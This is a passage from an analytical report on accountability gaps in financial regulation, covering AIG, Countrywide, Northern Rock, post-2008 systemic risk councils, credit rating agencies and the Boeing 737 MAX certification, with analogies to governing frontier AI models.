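The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not supervise AIG but had started to worry about it. In August 2008 the OTS told New York Fed officials that it was comfortable with AIG's access to cash. The officials disagreed, and one of their analysts soon listed six reasons for concern, including the collateral demands and AIG's limited emergency credit. The analysis was largely right but came only about a month before the rescue. This overlap between regulators might have helped much more if the New York Fed had had a reason to examine AIG two years earlier.

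Other regulators had been relying on AIG without examining it. European banks bought its swaps partly because their own regulators let banks with swaps hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The swaps made each bank look safer but left many banks dependent on the same company. This was unchecked delegation, since the banks' regulators relied on a guarantee that AIG's supervisor barely examined.

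The Joint Forum, an international group of banking, securities and insurance regulators, asked in 2005 whether credit risk was accumulating in a few places. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* quotes the group's conclusion that it had "not found evidence of 'hidden concentrations' of credit risk". The group thought the specialist firms that guaranteed debts had invested heavily in expertise, and noted that regulators, rating agencies and market participants were all scrutinising them, but it advised banks to check that companies such as AIG could pay. Its conclusion was wrong even though it included the right kinds of regulator and had asked the right question.

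Congress eventually abolished the OTS, but that did not settle who was responsible for AIG. *AIG Remains in TARP*, a 2012 report from the special inspector general for the bailout programme, reported that AIG's non-insurance financial business had gone more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator.

### The Fed and the mortgage lenders

The law was much less of an obstacle for mortgages. In 1994 Congress instructed the Fed to prohibit mortgage practices it found unfair or deceptive, by any kind of lender. The Fed issued no broad rules under this law until July 2008, after the market for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) had already collapsed. The Inquiry Commission calls this the prime example of regulators disregarding the warning signs, because the Fed was "the one entity empowered" to set prudent standards for mortgage lending.

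The Fed therefore had the power to act and, on a natural reading of the law, the duty, so the rules made it responsible for the risk of bad mortgages. It could still avoid acting by not finding practices unfair. The Inquiry Commission attributes the Fed's passivity largely to a widespread belief, championed by Fed chairman Alan Greenspan, that markets correct themselves and financial firms can police themselves. An official who sincerely believes this may leave a problem alone even without fearing blame or expecting another agency to step in.

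Enforcement was closer to a case of overlapping agencies with none in charge. Federal agencies examined banks and thrifts, while independent lenders answered mainly to state regulators and the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC could sue these lenders but did not routinely examine them. A single mortgage might pass from a broker to an independent lender and then to a Wall Street bank, which packaged it for investors, and no supervisor followed it through all these steps. According to the Inquiry Commission, everyone in this chain believed they could quickly pass the risk to the next person.

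Some states tried to restrain abusive lending, but federal regulators shielded the companies they supervised from state laws. In 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued rules on when federal law overrides state law for national banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rules in *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006) and recommended that the OCC clarify how state consumer protection laws applied to these banks.

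The OCC and the OTS competed for banks to supervise, and exemption from state law helped them attract banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine* takes one of its headings from a federal regulator's remark that "immunity from many state laws is a significant benefit". Banks that operate in fifty states have a reasonable case for wanting a single set of rules, but the two agencies exempted banks from state safeguards without supervising them more strictly to compensate. The exemption does not account for most subprime lending, however, since many of the lenders were not federally chartered and states could still regulate them.

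### Countrywide's new regulator

Countrywide Financial, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, went further and changed its regulators. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that the company planned to give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. The OTS would replace the OCC as the bank's regulator and the Fed as the parent company's. The OTS approved the change in March 2007.

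Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said that the new charter aligned the company's supervision with its strategy, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*. That may have been true, since Countrywide and the OTS both specialised in home loans. But the new rules were also easier. For example, HousingWire reported that when Countrywide relaxed the terms of a struggling borrower's loan, the Fed and the OCC required it to record a loss immediately, while the OTS let it avoid doing so if it persuaded the agency that the house was still worth enough. In June 2007 Countrywide changed the terms of about 2,000 loans, roughly twice as many as in a typical month the year before.

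The OTS also had a financial reason to be lenient. It and the OCC relied on fees from the institutions they supervised, and the Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argues that both hesitated to take any action that might drive a bank to another regulator. The incentive it describes is real, though the center campaigns against abusive lending and so is not neutral.

Countrywide's case is only a loose example of leaderless overlap, because the group always had a supervisor. More than one agency could supervise it, and it chose which one did. Its executives had recognised as early as September 2004 that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", and they made most of those loans under the Fed and the OCC, before the group changed its charter. The change therefore cannot have caused most of the loans. It does show that a company might switch regulators if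 its current ones became stricter, and every regulator knew this.

It is hard to tell from one company whether the choice of regulator makes a measurable difference, because firms that seek out a lenient supervisor probably differ from other firms to begin with. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks. The two supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Because the schedule does not depend on how a bank is doing, a systematic difference between their ratings must come mainly from the examiners.

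Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their risks. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. The study attributes the difference partly to the weight state examiners gave the local economy and partly to their resources. It found no support for the suspicion that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs in the industry.

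These results make it plausible that a bank could gain by changing supervisor, though they compare state with federal agencies, not the OTS with the OCC. They also provide an argument for overlap, because a bank with a lenient state examiner still faced a stricter federal one at the next examination. Unlike Countrywide, such a bank could not choose only the examiner it preferred.

### Voluntary supervision of the investment banks

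The five largest American investment banks had an even wider choice. They too needed a group-wide supervisor to satisfy the European Union. Each owned a small deposit-taking institution, so the Fed or the OTS could have supervised the group, depending on that institution's charter. Instead, the banks lobbied the SEC to create a new programme for them.

The SEC had always focused on protecting investors and had never supervised firms to keep them from failing. Congress had not expressly authorised it to impose supervision on these groups, so the programme the SEC adopted in April 2004 was voluntary. The banks could use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they needed, and the SEC expected this to reduce the amount. Commissioner Harvey Goldschmid warned that if anything went wrong it would be "an awfully big mess", but officials assured the commissioners that the staff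 could cope.

The OTS objected that the SEC was intruding on its territory. According to Mark Olson, a former Fed governor, both agencies were promoting themselves aggressively to the banks. Fed staff later interviewed nine firms to find out why none of the investment banks had chosen the Fed as their supervisor. The Inquiry Commission reports that the main reason was that the Fed's supervision was more comprehensive than the alternatives. This is unusually direct evidence of forum shopping because it comes from the firms themselves.

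When Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five banks, joined the programme, SEC examiners found several weaknesses. The agency also knew that the bank had borrowed heavily and held many mortgage securities, but did not ask it to borrow less or keep more cash. The SEC then postponed the next annual examination because it was reorganising its staff. Examiners were on site for that examination, more than two years after the previous one, in the week Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

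Only weak evidence supports some critics' claim that the SEC's new capital rules caused the banks' heavy borrowing. The banks' borrowing relative to their capital rose under the programme, but it had been even higher in the late 1990s.

The SEC's mandate was weak on paper, since a bank that disliked its demands could in principle leave the programme. The SEC also relied on the banks' own models to measure risk. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008 and said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to *No more investment banks, says SEC*. His remark implied that the SEC had lacked the power to restrain the banks, but Goldschmid and the Inquiry Commission thought it had plenty in practice. A bank that left would have had to find another supervisor that the Europeans would accept, so leaving was harder than the word "voluntary"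 suggests.

### Northern Rock and Britain's three authorities

Britain divided the work differently. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and securities firms alike. The Bank of England monitored the financial system as a whole and could lend in an emergency, while the Treasury was responsible for the law and for public money. A memorandum set out how the three should work together.

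Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, financed long-term home loans largely by borrowing in financial markets, which stopped lending to it in August 2007. When news broke in September that it had requested emergency support, depositors queued outside its branches. The *Fifth Report* of the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, describes this as the first British bank run since Victorian times.

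The Independent reported that the committee found "a substantial failure of regulation" by the FSA. The FSA had a clear duty to supervise Northern Rock, and no gap between mandates prevented it from questioning how the bank financed itself. It acknowledged "clearly supervisory failings" in *FSA replies to Treasury's allegations of failure*.

The division of powers mattered more once Northern Rock was in trouble. According to *King questioned over Northern Rock debacle*, Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, told the committee that four apparently unconnected laws had combined to prevent the Bank from lending in secret. King would also have preferred a quick takeover by a stronger bank, but the rules on takeovers of listed companies were too slow. John McFall, the committee's chairman, thought there was something "fundamentally wrong" with the three-way structure. They could both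 be right, because even a clear leader would have needed legal powers to deal with a failing bank, and those powers did not exist. The accountability gap at this stage came partly from overlapping bodies with no clear leader and partly from a mandate without the powers to carry it out.

The Treasury was no better prepared. A second parliamentary committee, which examines public spending, found that the run had "caught flat-footed" the Treasury, according to the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). While the Treasury was supporting Northern Rock with billions of pounds, the bank made another £750 million of high-risk loans. The Treasury nationalised the bank in February 2008 without checking the quality of its loans independently, and did not sufficiently challenge the bank's forecast that house prices would stay much the same until 2012.

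The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) recommended giving new powers over failing banks to a new deputy governor of the Bank of England rather than to the FSA, because the system needed "creative tension". The MPs wanted a single authority to be clearly in charge of a failing bank, and they wanted someone outside the FSA who might notice if its supervision had been too lax.

### Did fragmentation cause the crisis?

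Northern Rock's collapse is hard to reconcile with the view that the number of American regulators caused the crisis. British banks could not threaten to move to a rival of the FSA, yet its supervision still failed. Ireland and Iceland each had one main financial supervisor, and their banking systems also collapsed. Three Republican members of the Inquiry Commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, made a similar point in their dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They noted that large firms failed in European countries with different and often stricter regulation. They listed ten essential causes, including cheap credit from abroad and a housing bubble. They rejected too little regulation as a general explanation, but accepted that ineffective supervision was partly to blame for the failures at Countrywide and AIG.

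A fourth member, Peter Wallison, dissented separately and blamed government policies that promoted home ownership. He wrote that the inquiry never found evidence that credit default swaps or other unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). The majority thought they did. The commissioners divided along party lines, so neither side's account can settle what caused the crisis. But they disagreed most about the cause of the crisis as a whole, and that dispute does not affect the dates of the OTS's reviews or the SEC's missed examination.

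Several of the worst American failures also occurred where responsibility was clear. Washington Mutual was a large thrift whose primary federal regulator was the OTS. At a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2010, Senator Carl Levin asked why federal regulators had seen the shoddy lending and understood the risk, "but let the banks do it anyway". The OCC knew that Citibank had promised to buy back billions of dollars of short-term debt if investors stopped wanting it. It checked whether the bank had a procedure for approving such promises, but not what would happen if the bank had to keep them all at once, as it did in 2007.

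Regulators' attitudes are a rival explanation for much of this. The Inquiry Commission recounts that an FDIC annual report carried a photograph of John Reich, then the FDIC's vice chairman, and James Gilleran, then director of the OTS, joining three bankers in attacking a stack of regulations with a chainsaw and pruning shears. Reich later ran the OTS. Regulators with these views might have supervised lightly under any division of mandates. But attitudes and structure are hard to separate, because an agency that depends on fees and can lose its largest customers has a reason to favor light supervision and appoint people who agree.

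American financial regulation had been divided among agencies for decades without a crisis on the scale of 2008, so division alone cannot explain why one came then. The division may have become more dangerous as mortgages, insurance and securities trading were combined in products that crossed the old boundaries between regulators.

The cases support the claim that fragmentation left some risks without a capable regulator and gave firms a way to avoid strict supervision, but not the broader claim that it caused the crisis. If Congress had merged the OTS, the OCC and the Fed's bank supervisors in 2000, Countrywide could not have switched regulators, and AIG would have faced a supervisor with many more staff. But the swaps would still have been outside everyone's mandate, and the mortgage rules would still have depended on officials who trusted lenders to police themselves. And if the merged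 supervisor had been comfortable with AIG's finances in August 2008, there might have been no other agency to disagree.

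## The record of councils created after 2008 to watch the whole system

After the 2008 crisis, most governments kept their separate financial regulators and added a systemic risk council, a body in which several authorities jointly watch for threats to the whole financial system. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, counted such committees in 12 of 58 countries before the crisis and in 47 by 2017. Each was supposed to notice dangers, such as AIG's swaps, that built up between regulators. The councils' powers differ greatly, as the American, European and British ones show.

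### Three designs

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other voting members are an independent insurance expert and the heads of eight federal agencies, including the Fed and the SEC. The Act tells the council to identify threats to financial stability and gaps in regulation. Its strongest power is designation, which puts a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision and stricter rules and requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary. If the danger comes from an activity common to many firms, the council can only recommend tougher standards to the regulator in charge, which must adopt them or explain in writing why it will not.

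The Treasury secretary answers to Congress for the council's work. Dodd-Frank also requires every voting member to sign a yearly statement that either affirms that government and industry are taking all reasonable steps to protect the system or lists what else they should do. This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands because each agency head must take a position individually. But the Act sets no penalty for a member whose reassurance turns out to be wrong.

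The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which also dates from 2010, can issue warnings and recommendations to governments and regulators but cannot give orders. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and its members include the governors of the EU's national central banks, the heads of three European supervisory authorities and academic advisers. Recipients of a recommendation must report what they have done or justify doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the European Commission and the Council of the EU, and it can publish its view. Its chair answers questions in the European Parliament. In Bovens's terms, the ESRB is closer to a forum than to the owner of a risk. It can embarrass those who ignore its recommendations, but it depends on others to impose any further consequences.

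Britain gave its council, the Financial Policy Committee, real powers. The governor of the Bank of England chairs it, and the other members are mostly senior Bank officials and outside experts. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority, the markets regulator, is also a member, and a Treasury official attends without a vote. The committee can order the bank and market regulators to use tools that Parliament has approved, such as limits on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. It also sets one important capital requirement itself, which it raised in March 2016 and lowered after the Brexit vote. On other matters it makes recommendations, which the two regulators must follow or explain why they haven't. Its members answer to the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

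Suppose each council notices a dangerous boom in large mortgages. The FPC can order a limit on them. The ESRB can recommend a limit to a national government and wait for its reply. The American council can recommend stricter standards to the banking agencies, but the heads of those agencies sit on the council and may have voted against the recommendation.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and organisations such as the International Monetary Fund. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) requires it to address regulatory gaps, but the FSB decides by consensus and the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. It relies on peer review and publicity, and reports to the G20 governments, whose own officials make up most of its membership. In June 2026 its members named powerful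 frontier models as one of two new developments complicating the risks to finance, because they may sharply increase cyber risks, according to FSB (2026). That month the FSB also published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for financial firms to choose from, which it has since finalised. The law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, though some of them would help. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that in November the FSB was worried about the debt companies were taking on to invest in AI.

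### What became of the American designations

The American council used its main power four times, designating AIG, GE Capital and the insurer Prudential in 2013 and another insurer, MetLife, in 2014. Its insurance expert voted against designating MetLife. Business Insurance (2016) reported that MetLife was the only insurer to challenge its designation in court.

Collyer (2016) ruled for MetLife in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, finding that the council had departed from definitions in its own guidance. That guidance had led companies to expect an assessment of how likely they were to get into financial trouble, but the council assumed that MetLife was already in trouble and assessed the effects on others. The judge called the process "fatally flawed", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal*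 (2016). She also faulted the council for ignoring what designation would cost the company. In the law firm Dechert's summary, *MetLife opinion turns the tables on FSOC*, a council that does not know the costs cannot know whether designation does significantly more harm than good.

The court properly protected MetLife from a council that had not followed its own rules, but the ruling also made designation harder to justify. The council had originally assumed that a company was in distress and traced the consequences, an approach that suits rare disasters whose probability nobody can estimate well. If a council had needed to show in 2007 that AIG was likely to fail, it would have found little market evidence, and AIG's own supervisor would have disagreed. The council must also defend a designation in court, whereas a company it ignores has no reason to sue. In the volunteer's dilemma, this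 makes acting more burdensome without changing the burden of waiting.

The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. By then the council had released GE Capital, which had sold most of its business, and AIG, which had become much smaller since the crisis. It released Prudential in October 2018. GE Capital's case can count as a success because designation gave the company a reason to become less dangerous, although its parent also had commercial reasons to shrink it. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted in 2026 that the council had not designated a company since MetLife, more than a decade earlier.

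Meanwhile, successive administrations rewrote the council's guidance on when to designate individual firms. The 2019 version told the council to deal with risky activities first. It would consider individual firms only if that approach could not adequately address the risk and the expected benefits justified the costs, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The Biden administration's 2023 version made designation easier, according to a commercial property lenders' trade association in CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank "Systemically Important" Designation* (2026). In March 2026 the council, chaired by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, voted unanimously to propose a return to much of the 2019 approach. The proposal would also, for the first time, have the council consider impediments to economic growth and economic security when it identifies risks to financial stability,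 according to Sullivan & Cromwell. In July the council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting.

A reasonable argument for starting with activities is that if twenty firms make the same dangerous bet, designating the largest may just move the business to the other nineteen. But the council cannot regulate activities itself, so this approach sends the problem back to the separate agencies. It works if one of them has authority over the activity and is willing to use it. Before 2008, no agency had that authority over AIG's swaps.

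The council's work on AI has changed in a similar way. It first flagged AI as a financial risk in December 2023, mentioning cyber risks and unreliable models (Insurance Journal, 2023). Two years later it had an AI working group, one of four areas of work under a plan that included "a pro-growth agenda", according to the minutes (FSOC, 2025). FSOC (2026), a summary of an April roundtable with industry, says the discussions would inform recommendations on barriers to innovation. The council still looks at danger, and its July meeting also covered cybersecurity. But its mandate is the stability of the American financial system. An AI-enabled attack on payment networks would fall within that mandate, while an attack on water plants would concern the council only through its effects on banks and markets.

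### Two dangers that councils had already seen

Parts of the financial system broke down in spring 2020 and autumn 2022 in ways that a council had examined years earlier.

The first case involved American money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw cash daily. Investors had fled these funds in 2008. In August 2012 the chair of the SEC, which regulates them, gave up on further reform because most of her fellow commissioners would not support it. That November the council issued draft recommendations to the SEC, which was the kind of useful overlap Landau had in mind. The SEC returned to the subject and adopted new rules in 2014.

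One of those rules let a fund charge fees or suspend withdrawals if its most liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. When the pandemic frightened investors in March 2020, they rushed to withdraw again, and the Fed and the Treasury again had to support the funds. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets reviewed the episode that December. It found that the funds that lend to companies and serve large investors had lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks, and that the 30% threshold seemed to have given investors a reason to leave before a fund could suspend withdrawals. The SEC later removed the link between the threshold and the suspension of withdrawals. So the council had identified the right danger and helped get a reluctant agency to act, but it had no control over the remedy. The working group's four members, the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, also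 sat on the council, so they were reviewing a system they were responsible for.

The other case involved British pension funds, which had used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds to bet on government bonds with borrowed money. If bond prices fell, the LDI funds had to hand over collateral quickly, and those without enough cash had to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further. The FPC had published an assessment of this danger in 2018. In September 2022 the government announced large unfunded tax cuts and bond prices collapsed. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee that the four-day rise in long-term bond yields was more than twice the largest since 2000. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

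Several regulators each oversaw part of this problem. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the pension schemes, but its job was to protect pensions, not the bond market. The Financial Conduct Authority oversaw the firms that managed the LDI funds. Most of the funds that pooled money from several pension schemes were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg and regulated there. The FPC could see the whole chain, but Parliament had given it tools for banks and mortgages, and it could not give orders to the Pensions Regulator. The FPC recommended a minimum level of resilience for LDI funds only after the crisis, when it said they should be able to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. It also recommended giving the Pensions Regulator a remit to consider financial stability.

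Better tools might not have been enough, because the committee had not expected such a sharp move and might have set its limits too low. Still, even the most powerful of the three councils lacked the power to carry out its mandate once the danger appeared outside banking. Official reviews like these also leave out any dangers that councils averted without public notice.

### Do stronger councils act more?

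Edge and Liang tested whether a council's design affects what it does by looking at the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that authorities can make banks hold while lending is booming and release in a downturn. The buffer is a good test of willingness to act early because raising it imposes costs at once, usually when everyone is making money, and nobody can prove that it prevented anything if it works.

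Of the 47 committees, Edge and Liang classed only 13 as strong. These had a basis in legislation, a designated chair, a voting process, and a tool such as setting the buffer or making another agency comply or explain. The 13 weakest mostly had no formal legal basis, seldom voted and had few tools. Using data on 54 countries from 2015 to 2019, and allowing for differences in credit growth, the wider economy and losses in the last crisis, the study estimated how likely a country was to have the buffer switched on:

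| Type of committee | Average number of agencies | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 21% | 50% | 12% |
| Weakest | 7% | 18% | 3% |

Stronger committees were about three times as likely as weaker ones to use the buffer. They also responded more when credit grew unusually fast. After two years of such growth, the probability of using the buffer rose from 21% to 50% in countries with the strongest committees, but only from 7% to 18% in those with the weakest.

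The number of agencies mattered at least as much. By these estimates, a strong committee of five agencies was less likely to use the buffer than a weak committee of two. Countries whose committees had more than three agencies were less likely to use it than countries that gave the job to a single authority. Edge and Liang attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating. The committees they studied ranged from two agencies to nine, so the American council, with nine agencies and an independent expert voting, is among the largest.

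These results rest on few cases, since only 14 countries had switched the buffer on by 2019. When Edge and Liang left out Britain and France, where the committee itself sets the buffer, the effect of a strong committee shrank and became statistically doubtful. Countries that take financial crises seriously may also be the ones that both create strong committees and use the buffer, and controlling for past losses may not fully account for this. The study also did not assess whether each decision was right, so it cannot show that countries using the buffer more were using it well. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), still reaches the same main conclusion about stronger committees.

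A second test in the 2020 paper found that strong committees had no effect on the capital surcharges countries set for their largest banks. International rules leave little discretion over those surcharges, so a committee had less to decide. Decisions about frontier models are more like decisions about the buffer, because nobody has an agreed formula for when a model is too dangerous to release.

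### A committee of the same agencies

Timothy Geithner, Treasury secretary when Congress created the American council, said the aim was to take authority "diffused around a bunch of people" and move it to a central place. Critics reply that the same people still have most of that authority. Each member of the council runs an agency with its own laws, budget and congressional overseers. An agency head who votes to criticise a colleague's supervision can expect criticism in return. The council also allows a regulator that ignored a danger to say that watching the whole system was the council's job. Yet the council has few staff for that job. Its office and that of its insurance expert will have a combined $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

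The Government Accountability Office made a similar criticism in 2016, when it asked Congress to consider matching the council's powers to its mission. Edge and Liang ask whether the spread of weak committees has made accountability for financial stability "more clear or more obscure". They discuss whether many politicians may have created committees as a symbol to show angry voters that somebody was now in charge. Their earlier paper, *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* (2019), concluded that about half of the countries lacked structures that could act or direct others to act, and avoid inertia.

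Defenders of weak councils argue that monitoring is valuable even without power. A council that must publish a report every year cannot easily claim that nobody asked it to think about a danger, and its members learn what the others know. That might have helped with AIG if it had happened early enough. In the water-plant case, a monthly meeting might have been enough for the four bodies to combine their evidence. The money market fund case shows that a recommendation can sometimes get a stalled agency to act.

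Edge and Liang's results give this defence some support. Countries were most likely to use the buffer, with a probability of 45% to 50%, where a committee or finance ministry set it or a committee formally advised on it. The probability was 13% to 18% where a central bank or bank regulator decided. Edge and Liang suggest that a body with a new duty to decide had to build a process for assessing the risk, while existing regulators could fit the question into their old routines. But the effect was not statistically reliable for advisory committees examined separately, so advice alone may not achieve much.

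The case for these councils is strongest where agencies have enough power but lack each other's information, and weakest where they already share it but none has the power to act. A duty only to monitor can also make it seem that someone is responsible for a risk when no one is. The European requirement to act or explain is a simple safeguard against this, because it makes a named authority either accept the task or refuse it in writing.

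### Proposals for an AI stability board

Some proposals would copy the international version of this model. Robert Fay of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has proposed a Digital Stability Board, patterned on the FSB, to coordinate standards for data, digital platforms and AI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), called for a Geotechnology Stability Board that would help national regulators respond to threats from AI before they spread. AI resembles finance in that it crosses borders and changes faster than treaties do. But most of the FSB's members already had legal power over banks or markets at home, so they could turn an informal agreement into binding rules. Many AI testing institutes cannot delay a release, so a board of such institutes would have little power to coordinate.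 A national council modelled on the FPC could do more if a legislature gave it specific tools in advance, such as the power to postpone a model's release. The legislature would also have to decide which companies those tools covered, and the pension fund crisis shows the risk of covering only the kinds of companies involved in the last disaster.

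## Official inquiries: credit ratings and delegated aircraft certification

Many regulators leave much of the work of identifying dangerous securities, aircraft or AI models to private assessors, non-government bodies whose judgement they rely on. A rating agency or a manufacturer's own engineers often know the product better than officials do, can start as soon as a company needs an answer, and cost taxpayers little. But if the regulator never questions their work, the result is unchecked delegation.

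Official inquiries have examined two such cases closely: the credit ratings behind the 2008 crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

### How ratings became part of the rules

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The best rating is triple-A. In 1975 the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies rated highly, because it could not study thousands of bonds itself and the agencies already did. Other regulators adopted the idea. Under US bank rules that took effect in 2002, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 of mortgage securities rated triple-B, but only $1.60 if they were rated triple-A.

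Investors originally paid for ratings through subscriptions, but from around 1970 the agencies charged bond issuers instead. A bank selling a mortgage security could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous one. Strict agencies lost business, and the regulators who relied on strict ratings did not pay for them. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

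### Turning risky mortgages into triple-A securities

Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages of equal size, each with a 10% chance of default. For simplicity, assume a default wipes out the whole loan. The bank sells the right to the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs the first 15 defaults and the middle tranche the next five, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

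If borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce, about ten will default, and the chance of more than 20 defaults is 0.08%. The senior tranche is therefore very safe, even though every loan behind it is risky.

The middle tranche has a 4% chance of a loss, which makes it harder to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how banks solved this problem with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which created new demand for the lower-rated tranches. A bank could combine the middle tranches of ten different pools and divide the combination into new tranches. If the top tranche of this CDO loses money only when at least four of the ten middle tranches do, and the pools are unrelated, its calculated chance of a loss is 0.04%, which is lower than the original senior tranche's.

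Now suppose all the borrowers depend on the same housing market, which has a one-in-five chance of a slump. Each borrower has a 30% chance of default in a slump and a 5% chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%).

| Investment | Chance of a loss if defaults are unrelated | Chance of a loss if a slump affects every borrower |
|---|---|---|
| One mortgage | 10% | 10% |
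| Middle tranche | 4% | 20% |
| Senior tranche | 0.08% | 20% |
| Top slice of the CDO | 0.04% | 20% |

A slump causes about 30 defaults in every pool, enough to reach the senior tranche almost every time. Adding more loans to the pool would not help, because it evens out only the bad luck of individual borrowers. Investors in a senior tranche lose about an eighth of their money, while investors in the CDO lose everything because it consists entirely of middle tranches, which the slump wipes out.

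The rating agencies allowed for some correlation between defaults, but not enough. Nicolas Weill, who ran the Moody's team monitoring mortgage securities, told the Inquiry Commission that in early 2007 the agency believed the securities it had rated were sufficiently protected against losses (Weill (2010), *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). That July, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) began downgrading them in large numbers. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or took other action on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report. The subcommittee found that the two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their triple-A ratings on such securities to junk.

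The downgrades did further damage because they led investors to sell securities that no longer counted as investment grade. If one bank misjudges a bond, only that bank suffers, but these misjudgments caused a common-mode failure because thousands of institutions and several regulators were relying on the same few agencies.

Insurance Journal reported that internal documents released by the Senate panel showed that both rating agencies had failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market.

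### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to remove its reliance on credit ratings. The SEC dropped them from its capital rule for brokers. For mortgage securities, bank regulators replaced them with a formula based on how many borrowers are behind on payments and how much loss the tranche is protected from. But the requirement did not apply to the states, which regulate insurers and still use ratings to set much of the capital insurers must hold. Many other countries also kept ratings in their bank rules.

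Congress made few changes to how credit rating agencies earn their money. The Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would at least have given them a reason to compete on something other than favorable ratings.

Dodd-Frank removed a rule that had shielded credit rating agencies from the liability accountants face when a prospectus quotes their work. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required some issuers of asset-backed securities to include ratings in their prospectuses, so new sales stalled, and within days SEC staff let those issuers leave them out. The agencies could resist accountability because the market could not function without them, and regulators had helped create that dependence.

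### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design of a new type of airliner meets its safety rules before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States. The FAA has delegated parts of this work for more than 50 years. Under a programme created in 2005, some employees paid by the manufacturer examine designs and approve them on the FAA's behalf.

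*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep the new or safety-critical ones. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

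The FAA had few people to supervise Boeing's certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them had little experience.

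### The software that nobody reviewed as a whole

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was pitched up steeply. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly during a normal flight.

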